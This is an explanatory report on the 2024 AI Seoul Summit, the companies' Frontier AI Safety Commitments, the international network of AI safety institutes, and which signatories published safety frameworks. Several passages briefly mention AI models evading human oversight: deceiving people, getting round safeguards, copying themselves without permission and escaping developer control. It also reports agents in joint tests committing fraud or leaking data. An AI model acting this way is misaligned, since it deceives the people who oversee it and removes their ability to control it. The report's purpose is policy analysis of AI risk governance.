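# The AI Seoul Summit of 2024 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

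## What was the AI Seoul Summit, and what came of the governments' agreements?

The AI Seoul Summit was an intergovernmental meeting on artificial intelligence, co-hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Governments adopted three texts there. Sixteen AI companies separately agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to publish policies for managing severe risks from frontier AI. Frontier AI here means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

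The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the meeting's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there, as did the European Union. Britain and the US each announced an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and the participants set up a panel of experts to report on the science. They also wanted a new summit every six months to keep up with the technology, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023) reports that on the opening day Britain named South Korea as host in six months and France in a year.

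The organisers billed Seoul, held only six months after the previous summit, as a "mini summit" ahead of the full gathering in France. They also dropped "safety" from the title, and President Yoon Suk Yeol said in opening the summit that the discussion would expand to innovation and inclusivity. This was probably partly because policy debate had moved on to data, electricity and market concentration. South Korea's industrial interests are also visible in the ministers' text, which encourages low-power AI chips, and in the Korean science minister's promise to share the country's successes with such chips.

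Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired the leaders' meeting, held by video on 21 May. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* lists participants including US Vice President Kamala Harris, the leaders of France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and company heads such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Technology ministers met in person in Seoul the next day, while South Korea's foreign ministry ran an AI Global Forum at the same location with mostly the same people.

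Turnout was lower than at Bletchley, though not as low as seemed likely in April. That month, a Reuters story published by Daily Sabah as *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024) reported that the Canadian and Dutch governments would not attend. But Canada's prime minister joined the video session, and both countries signed the ministers' text.

The summit took place during a busy month for AI safety. The expert panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had just published its interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. On 20 May, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that society was doing far less than rapid AI progress might require. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks, had resigned the week before, and the company disbanded the team. PauseAI, which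 campaigns to halt the training of more powerful models, held protests in several countries. On 21 May, the day the summit opened, EU member states gave final approval to the AI Act, the bloc's binding law on AI.

### The three texts

All three are political statements with no enforcement or penalties. The Australian Government published their full wording in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

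Ten countries and the EU adopted the **Seoul Declaration** on 21 May: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In it they describe safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, support creating more safety institutes, and call for compatible national rules on AI. They promise to "actively include" a wide range of outside groups in discussions of AI governance, but only "note" the companies' Commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out that most of this repeats Bletchley. The main additions were the promise of active inclusion and the emphasis on compatible rules.

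The same eleven parties adopted an annex, the **Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science**. It is more practical. The signatories list steps that their institutes might take together:

- sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks;
- monitoring harms and safety incidents;
- exchanging or jointly building evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

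The list opens with "may include", and the items on sharing information and on evaluations are qualified with "as appropriate" and "where appropriate". The last paragraph states a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", which was the part that mattered most later.

The **Seoul Ministerial Statement** followed on 22 May. Its signatory list includes 27 countries and the European Union, although a line near the top of the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions only the 27 nations. All ten countries of the Declaration signed. The other seventeen include India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so the signatories are a much less Western group than those of the other two documents.

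It is also the most specific of the three about danger. The ministers recognised that AI models could pose severe risks if they were able to give non-state actors meaningful help in developing or using chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying themselves without human permission. They accepted a role for governments in setting up frameworks to manage such risks and in promoting credible external evaluations of frontier models. They also planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe without measures to reduce it, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit.

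China signed none of the three. The organisers had invited it only to the ministers' day, as they had at Bletchley. According to the UK government, Chinese officials, academics and companies took part in the safety discussions in person. But MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the same day that China did not join the resulting agreement. China had signed at Bletchley, so this was formally a step back. The only Chinese signatory in Seoul was a company, Zhipu AI, which joined the Commitments.

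Several smaller announcements accompanied the texts. Britain offered up to £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks (Jackson, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit*). The UK institute said it would open an office in San Francisco, close to the leading AI companies. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, published a strategy for the American institute and planned a meeting of its counterparts later in the year (Ramage, 2024, *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*). Fourteen South Korean and international firms signed a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge on responsible development. Six of them were not among the sixteen signatories of the Commitments, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*.

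### Criticism at the time

One complaint was that the summit was smaller and vaguer than its predecessor at Bletchley. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that the extra topics had diluted what made Bletchley unusual among the many international meetings on AI. The hosts regarded the wider agenda as an achievement. Yoon's office argued that the Seoul summit had produced the first agreement among heads of state, where Bletchley's had been at ministerial level, and had made the series the only summit-level forum for AI governance as a whole. The leaders' agreement did outrank Bletchley's, but it had eleven signatories compared with twenty-nine. CSIS still thought the summit mattered, mainly because the number of safety institutes was growing, with Japan, South Korea and Canada planning their own.

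Other critics were concerned about who took part. More than 100 civil society organisations and trade unions had called Bletchley "a missed opportunity" because it left out workers and others whom AI affects. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that Seoul had not necessarily fixed this, and that the new institutes had little civil society involvement at board level. The governments addressed inclusion in a clause of the Declaration, but the clause has no mechanism to carry it out. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data was more positive about the discussion itself, which he thought had moved from speculative risks towards known harms, partly because of the British grants.

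The sharpest critics objected to the lack of binding rules. Davies compared AI with pharmaceuticals, where governments set strict standards for market approval and gave regulators the power to enforce them before all the evidence was available. He argued that a voluntary system gives companies the leverage because they can walk away, and that the longer governments wait, the more the industry will write its own rules. Not every critic wanted legislation. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop was unimpressed by the companies' promises, citing the team OpenAI had just disbanded, but he trusted politicians even less to regulate problems they did not fully understand.

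Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, presented Seoul as the start of a second phase. In this phase, companies would set limits beyond which they would not release a model, and governments would work out together where risks become severe. This does not really answer Davies, because it gives no regulator the power to refuse a model. The plan can still be judged by whether governments agreed on thresholds and whether their institutes came to work together.

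### Shared thresholds for severe risk

A threshold here is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, beyond which a model counts as intolerably dangerous unless someone reduces its risks. In aviation, for example, the US regulator requires the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. The ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals for AI thresholds ready by the French summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

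Much of the visible work ran through the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It opened a consultation, described in OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, and extended the deadline to 1 October 2024. A survey of experts ran that autumn. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people from government, business, academia and civil society, and 166 took part. They rated their agreement with 98 statements about four kinds of threshold:

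- risk thresholds, which set a limit on the probability and severity of harm;
- capability thresholds, which pair what a model can do with the safeguards it would then need;
- red lines, which rule out a capability whatever the safeguards;
- training compute thresholds, which use the amount of computation that went into a model as a rough stand-in for its danger.

Participants broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. Most thought that a company that crosses a threshold should say so publicly, but participants did not agree on what else it should do. They were also divided on how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be, and how much weight to give training compute, which is easy to measure but also easy to game. The survey may slightly overstate even this limited agreement.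 Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it had no direct question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and so may have suggested to participants that they are.

Risk thresholds were the subject of a two-hour session in Paris on 7 February, three days before the main summit. OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* lists a presentation of the survey, then two panels with speakers from nuclear safety, aviation research, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK institute. According to OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants repeatedly compared AI with older industries. Aviation can work with a figure like one in a billion because it has long records of failures. Frontier models are new, change constantly and have uses that nobody can list in advance, so there is little to estimate from. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds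 for it. Another difficulty was that developers can test for a capability, but governments care about the risk of harm, and there is no agreed method for estimating that risk from test results. The organisers closed with a list of open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

The consultation that the ministers had promised took place and was serious, but the Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. Six months later, Schuett and colleagues still thought it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

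This may have been because the problem was too hard or because governments had lost interest. The survey and the panel are good evidence that it was hard. But individual governments had already set cruder thresholds. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶ for its reporting rules. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations for the Paris summit, urged governments to adopt reasonable interim thresholds and revise them as the science improved, because models were advancing too quickly to wait. Governments could have done this collectively, but they did not.

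The politics had also changed. The French hosts shifted the emphasis from safety to the adoption of AI, as CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Bengio's panel delivered its full scientific report in time, as the ministers in Seoul had hoped, but the summit sidelined it, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* from RUSI, a British security think tank. The agenda would probably have had little room for even well-developed proposals on thresholds.

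### The network of safety institutes

The governments did better on their other promise. On 21 November 2024, in San Francisco, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's mission statement (2024) explicitly builds on the Seoul Statement of Intent. Its members differ slightly from the Statement's signatories. Kenya joined without having signed, while Germany and Italy, which had signed, are represented only through the EU.

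South Korea had no institute of its own when it hosted the summit. Yoon announced on 21 May that the country would set one up, and it opened in November, just after the San Francisco meeting. The government also committed $1.8 million a year for four years, through the institute's programme, to research on detecting and limiting the harms of AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.

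The network's main shared work has been three joint tests:

- In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered general academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.
- In February 2025 Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, which the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes.
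- The third, in July 2025, dealt with agents, meaning models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and the other covered cyberattack skills.

In the third exercise, agents behaved safely only about 60 to 70% of the time even on the most favourable subsets of tasks, against about 99% in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversation, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The comparison is loose, because the models and tasks were different and the dataset was small. The institutes also used other models as judges, which disagreed with human reviewers on roughly a quarter of cases, usually by being too lenient. The institutes cared more about learning how to test agents than about grading these ones, which they did not name.

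The United States was the network's first chair, but the participant lists for the second and third tests do not include it. It stayed in the network, and its representatives attended the directors' meeting in July 2025. Its institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hosted the members in San Diego that December. Its stated reasons for taking part have changed. In 2024 it spoke of tackling pressing safety problems together. By February 2026, the aims in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) were to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

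The long name in that title is the network's current one, which members adopted at San Diego. They also made Britain the network's coordinator, a role that Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute had recommended straight after Seoul. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described it as part of a wider trend. The British institute had already become the AI Security Institute.

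The network now produces guidance on measurement. In February 2026 it published a list of points on which members agreed, for instance that evaluators should state their purpose in advance and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes the open question of whether evaluations should use risk models at all, meaning explicit accounts of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. Any threshold for severe risk needs such an account, so the technical obstacle from the Paris panel was still there a year later.

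All ten founding members were still in the network when it met again in Seoul in July 2026. At that meeting, the network completed its first best-practice document, written for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the document's guidance on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and finding errors in a test. The members plan to focus their next round of guidance on agents.

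## What did the companies promise, and who signed?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a short voluntary text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. The signatories promise to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework before the French summit. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, but most of the other signatories had to write their first.

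Companies also affirm a list of current best practices. They will have staff and outsiders attack their models to find severe threats (red-teaming), work towards sharing information, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers and insiders. They will encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models can do and should not be used for. They will also research societal risks and use AI to tackle major world problems. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the Commitments build on earlier promises, including those the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023.

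The list sets no minimum for any practice. The eight numbered paragraphs that follow are more specific, especially the first four.

### Paragraphs I to IV

Under paragraph I, companies promise to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its mitigations work. They should also consider outside test results, for example from independent evaluators or their home government (that of the country where they are headquartered).

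In Paragraph II, the companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", to check whether a model has crossed one, and to monitor how close it is. They should explain how they chose each threshold, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and seek input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. A threshold can be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of use, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

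In paragraph III, companies promise to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds. Some mitigations change how the model behaves, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others protect its weights from theft, since a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

Paragraph IV covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Companies describe in advance the process they will follow, and continue developing and deploying the model only if they assess that the risk left after mitigation would stay below the threshold. In the final sentence, they commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds.

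Suppose, for example, that a fictional company called Larch worries its models could help people without scientific training make a biological weapon. It runs a trial in which two groups of novices attempt a harmless stand-in for such a project, one with the model's help and the other using only the internet. Larch sets its threshold at a 20-percentage-point increase in the success rate. At or above that level, it considers the risk intolerable unless mitigated. Its first three models raise the rate by 4, 17 and 31 points.

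| Result | What Larch has promised | What Larch decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points (well below) | To assess the model before release (I) and check it against the threshold (II) | Which risks to test for, whether to test during training, and whether outsiders see the results |
| 17 points (near) | To monitor how close the model is (II) and explain how mitigations will keep the risk within the threshold (III) | How close is too close, and how to treat the margin of error |
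| 31 points (above) | To follow its stated process, and continue only if the residual risk would be below the threshold (III and IV) | Which mitigations to use, how hard to try to defeat them, and whether the remaining risk is low enough |

Larch may still be able to release a model that crosses the threshold. If it adds filters that block questions about dangerous biology, repeats the trial and gets 6 points, it can release the third model. The commitment to stop applies only if the figure stays above 20 whatever Larch tries. Larch decides when it has run out of things to try, and the text sets no time limit for the search. The text also doesn't explicitly address withdrawing a model that is already on the market. Larch chose the threshold of 20 itself, and with a threshold of 35 all three models would have passed without any filters.

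Some early coverage made the promise sound stronger than this. The term "kill switch" in the title *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024) suggests a device for turning off a running system, but the promise is about a company's own decisions. Sloan also pointed out the promise's main limits: it has no legal weight, defines no specific thresholds, and does not bind competitors that did not join.

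### The remaining paragraphs and the loopholes

The other four paragraphs cover how companies organise and report this work. The companies promise to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks (V), to assign the necessary roles and resources (VI), to be publicly transparent about how they carry out these commitments (VII), and to explain how outsiders are involved (VIII).

Paragraph VII has a large exception that lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies make that judgment themselves. They should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. Paragraph VIII is weaker still, because companies need only explain how outsiders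 are involved "if at all", so a company could comply by reporting that it involves none.

No one has the job of checking whether companies comply, and there is no penalty if they don't.

The most important loophole comes before the numbered paragraphs. Because the science is changing, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that the companies publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Some flexibility was sensible in 2024, when nobody could reliably measure most of these risks. But the clause covers the approaches detailed in paragraphs I to VIII, which include the commitment to stop. Read literally, it could let a company weaken even that promise by publishing its reasons. One could reply that the three broader outcomes stay fixed, and that a company which drops the commitment to stop no longer manages its risks "effectively", as the first outcome requires, but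 the wording doesn't settle this.

The definition of frontier AI also limits the scope of the Commitments. If a company falls behind the most advanced models, the Commitments may not apply to any of its own. This is a strange result for a safety rule, because a model does not become less dangerous when a competitor releases a better one.

### Who signed

Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

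| Country | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

The four companies that signed later are quite different businesses. According to MLex (2025), NVIDIA mainly designs chips, Magic is trying to build artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding, MiniMax makes chatbots with characters, and 01.AI specialises in open-source language models.

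Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen. The organisers had wanted more Chinese signatories. According to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), they approached Chinese companies beforehand because they thought an agreement without them would be of limited use. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on an export-control list for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. MLex expected the listing to affect international cooperation (*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation*, 2025).

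Two of the signatories were Emirati, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and G42. The institute makes the Falcon models and is committed to releasing them as open source, according to *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024). That makes paragraph IV harder to honour, because a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download. G42 had received $1.5 billion from Microsoft a month before the summit, after promising to cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers over American worries that it was too close to Beijing. Fortune (2024) also notes that G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Input on thresholds from the UAE government would therefore hardly be an outside check on the company.

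DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot did not sign, although Singer considered all four to be working at or near the frontier by January 2025. In December 2024, however, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments that AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as closely mirroring the Seoul text. Both cover red-teaming and transparency. The Chinese version has more on data security and open-source models, but Singer found that it lacks Seoul's focus on setting red lines and planning what to do when a model crosses them. The missing material is roughly paragraphs II and IV, the core of the Commitments.

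### Early judgements

The British press release included more than twenty endorsements, mostly from signatories and invited experts. A few went beyond general praise. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the Commitments would lay the foundation for domestic laws. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The signatories did not all have the same dangers in mind. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was pleased that attention had moved towards misinformation, data security and bias, which are not the focus of most safety frameworks.

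Critics objected that companies would judge themselves. In remarks to The Guardian quoted by Jackson, Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, called it "problematic" for companies to decide what is dangerous and how to respond. Some evidence already supported this concern. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to give the British institute access to models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three had not yet done so. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough given this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

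Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety policies, was more enthusiastic than most of the critics. He thought the promise to publish frameworks was more real than almost any other the companies could have made. But he worried that few people read such documents closely, so a company could publish a nearly meaningless one without anybody noticing. He also regretted that the text didn't cover companies' internal use of their models, for instance to develop more AI, or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

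The Commitments don't mention either subject, though they don't exclude them. Paragraph I covers the whole life of a model, and "severe risks" could include a model that escapes its developer's control. But the Commitments don't list any specific risks, so a company can leave both out. The governments were more explicit the next day, when the ministers' statement named models that deceive people or copy themselves.

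### What counts as an intolerable risk?

The companies promised to set thresholds, but there was no agreed method for setting them, and researchers have since tried to supply one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the fullest early attempt, came from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley just before the Paris summit. It argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, because reliable data might not exist until a disaster has happened. Several of its recommendations would change the result for Larch.

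- **Uncertainty.** A company can compare either its average result or the top of its margin of error with the threshold. If Larch's 17 points could really be anything from 11 to 23, the second model passes on the first method and fails on the second. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger trial when the range overlaps the threshold.
- **The comparison.** Larch compared its models with the internet. If it had compared the third model with the second, the increase would have been only 14 points, and the model would have passed. Each new model could then add a little more danger without ever crossing the line. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, especially for models with downloadable weights.
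- **Safeguards.** Users can often get round a model's safeguards, or remove them by further training. Some thresholds should therefore ignore safeguards altogether, in which case Larch's filters would not rescue the third model. This is stricter than the Commitments, which count a risk as intolerable only if mitigations are inadequate.
- **Margin of safety.** Companies should set thresholds below the point of severe danger. For models with downloadable weights, this might be halfway to the level of a human expert.

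They propose thresholds in eight areas, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and job losses. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold is a model "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and scientific literature. They define "substantial" only as greater than detectable, and their examples of more precise thresholds still have x and y in place of percentages. A first draft covered only malicious use, and they added societal harms after consulting outside experts. It is much harder to say when job losses should stop a release than when help with a bioweapon should, and they accept that some thresholds should lead to restrictions on use rather than a halt.

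Another approach is to limit harm directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold but harder to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still recommends that companies state the maximum risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, because a company that releases a model is already accepting some level of risk.

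Cyberattacks have been a test case for risk thresholds. The Berkeley group returned to them in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which uses Bayesian networks to link the steps leading to a harm and update their probabilities as evidence comes in. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls clear thresholds in this area "inherently difficult" because defences keep changing and the same skills serve attackers and defenders.

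Practice has changed less than theory. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk. It also found that they measure increases in risk against different baselines, so two companies could report the same increase and mean different things by it.

Better methods would not settle who should choose the thresholds. In a survey of experts that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% thought third parties should set them. In spring 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattack skills, and that a later version might reach the threshold itself within months. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) praised Google for disclosing this and speeding up its mitigations, but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided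 where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

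## Which companies published a safety framework?

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public inventory of these documents. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. IBM and Samsung had published something other than a framework, and the remaining six companies had published nothing.

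| | Safety framework | Something else | Nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 10 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Later signatories | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All signatories | 12 | 2 | 6 | 20 |

So 60% of all signatories, and a slightly higher share of the original sixteen, produced the document they had promised, regardless of its quality or whether it came on time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also covers twelve frameworks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count eight companies that broke the promise, which means they include IBM and Samsung.

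### Who published when

The companies had until the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. The table lists the companies that published one, in rough order of date, followed by the other eight.

| Company | Document | First published | Met the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Yes |
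| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Yes |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Mid-2024 | Yes |
| Magic (joined 2025) | AGI Readiness Policy | Mid-2024 | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | Yes |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Probably |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Probably |
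| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Probably |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | At best with a draft |
| NVIDIA (joined 2025) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Unclear |
| IBM | Summary of its AI governance practices | By March 2025 | No safety framework |
| Samsung Electronics | On-device AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | No frontier framework |
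| Inflection AI | None | – | No |
| Mistral AI | None | – | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | No |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | – | No |
| MiniMax (joined 2025) | None | – | No |
| 01.AI (joined 2025) | None | – | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they could meet the deadline without publishing anything new. OpenAI's framework was still a beta version when the Paris summit opened, and the company did not replace it until April 2025. Naver and Magic published theirs within a few months of Seoul, and Magic's came out well before the company joined the Commitments.

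Most of the others published in the last days before the Paris summit. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which preserves part of METR's list, gives 3 February for Meta and 8 February for Microsoft. G42, Cohere and Amazon published in the same month, though the exact days are less certain. The companies might have written frameworks eventually, but the fact that so many finished in the same fortnight suggests that the deadline had an effect.

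All twelve documents had been published by the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but xAI's was still a draft. The copy METR analysed is dated 20 February, ten days after the deadline. Any delay by NVIDIA is easier to excuse, because it joined the Commitments only days before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI had equally little time, but still had no framework ten months later.

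### The documents from IBM and Samsung

IBM summarised its existing governance practices. Samsung wrote a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other product instead of in a data centre. These models have to be small, so they are unlikely to count as frontier AI.

METR's stricter count, which excludes IBM and Samsung, seems right. The companies had promised a framework for severe risks from frontier AI, but IBM's document isn't about managing severe risks and Samsung's is about a different kind of product. There is still a case for counting both, since METR described them in March 2025 as "similar documents" that the companies had published in response to the Commitments. Including them would raise the total from twelve to fourteen of twenty.

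METR also has a stake in the definition, because it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and worked with Anthropic on the first one. The inventory reflects METR's own view of what a framework should be, though that doesn't make its count wrong.

### The six that published nothing

Neither Mistral nor Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, had a public framework on 3 June 2026. That was the cut-off date for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. For 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, METR's inventory of December 2025 is still the best evidence.

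Z.ai had not published a safety framework when it answered the same institute's 2026 survey, writing "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". In November 2025, an indicator sheet from the institute had mistakenly listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress.

Z.ai did not explain the gap in that answer, but it told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe. It said it had not published the plan because the field is developing quickly and many uncertainties remain. That would be a weak reason for not publishing a safety framework, since twelve other companies published theirs despite the same uncertainty, and the Commitments let them change their approach later. Chinese developers also had a local framework to work from, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, released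 in July 2025 for other companies to adopt. It has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

Mistral did not answer the survey. Constantin (2026) reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC in September 2026 that the American debate about AI safety had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down. His remarks criticize competitors but don't explain why Mistral would withhold a framework. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, since it has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Zhang and colleagues note that the code requires developers to write a safety and security framework before putting their models on the market.

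Both companies take some precautions. Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Mistral previewed its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and planned to release the weights at the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, other partners and state authorities would try to find dangerous uses for the model.

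Neither Z.ai nor Mistral has published a threshold set in advance, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have led them to withhold the weights, or whether any result would have. This matters more for these two than for most signatories because they release their weights. Mistral also promotes the new model as one of the world's strongest for cybersecurity and points out that it performs tasks that several closed models refuse. Some of the other companies that haven't published a framework could perhaps argue that they don't build frontier AI and that the Commitments no longer apply to them. Mistral would find that harder to argue, because it advertises "frontier performance".

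### What the frameworks have in common

In most of the twelve frameworks, the company first works out how a model could contribute to a disaster. It then follows the sequence in the Commitments by setting thresholds, running tests, adding protections, and halting if those protections are not ready.

METR breaks this down into nine elements. The counts below come from METR's December 2025 edition of *Common Elements*.

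| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
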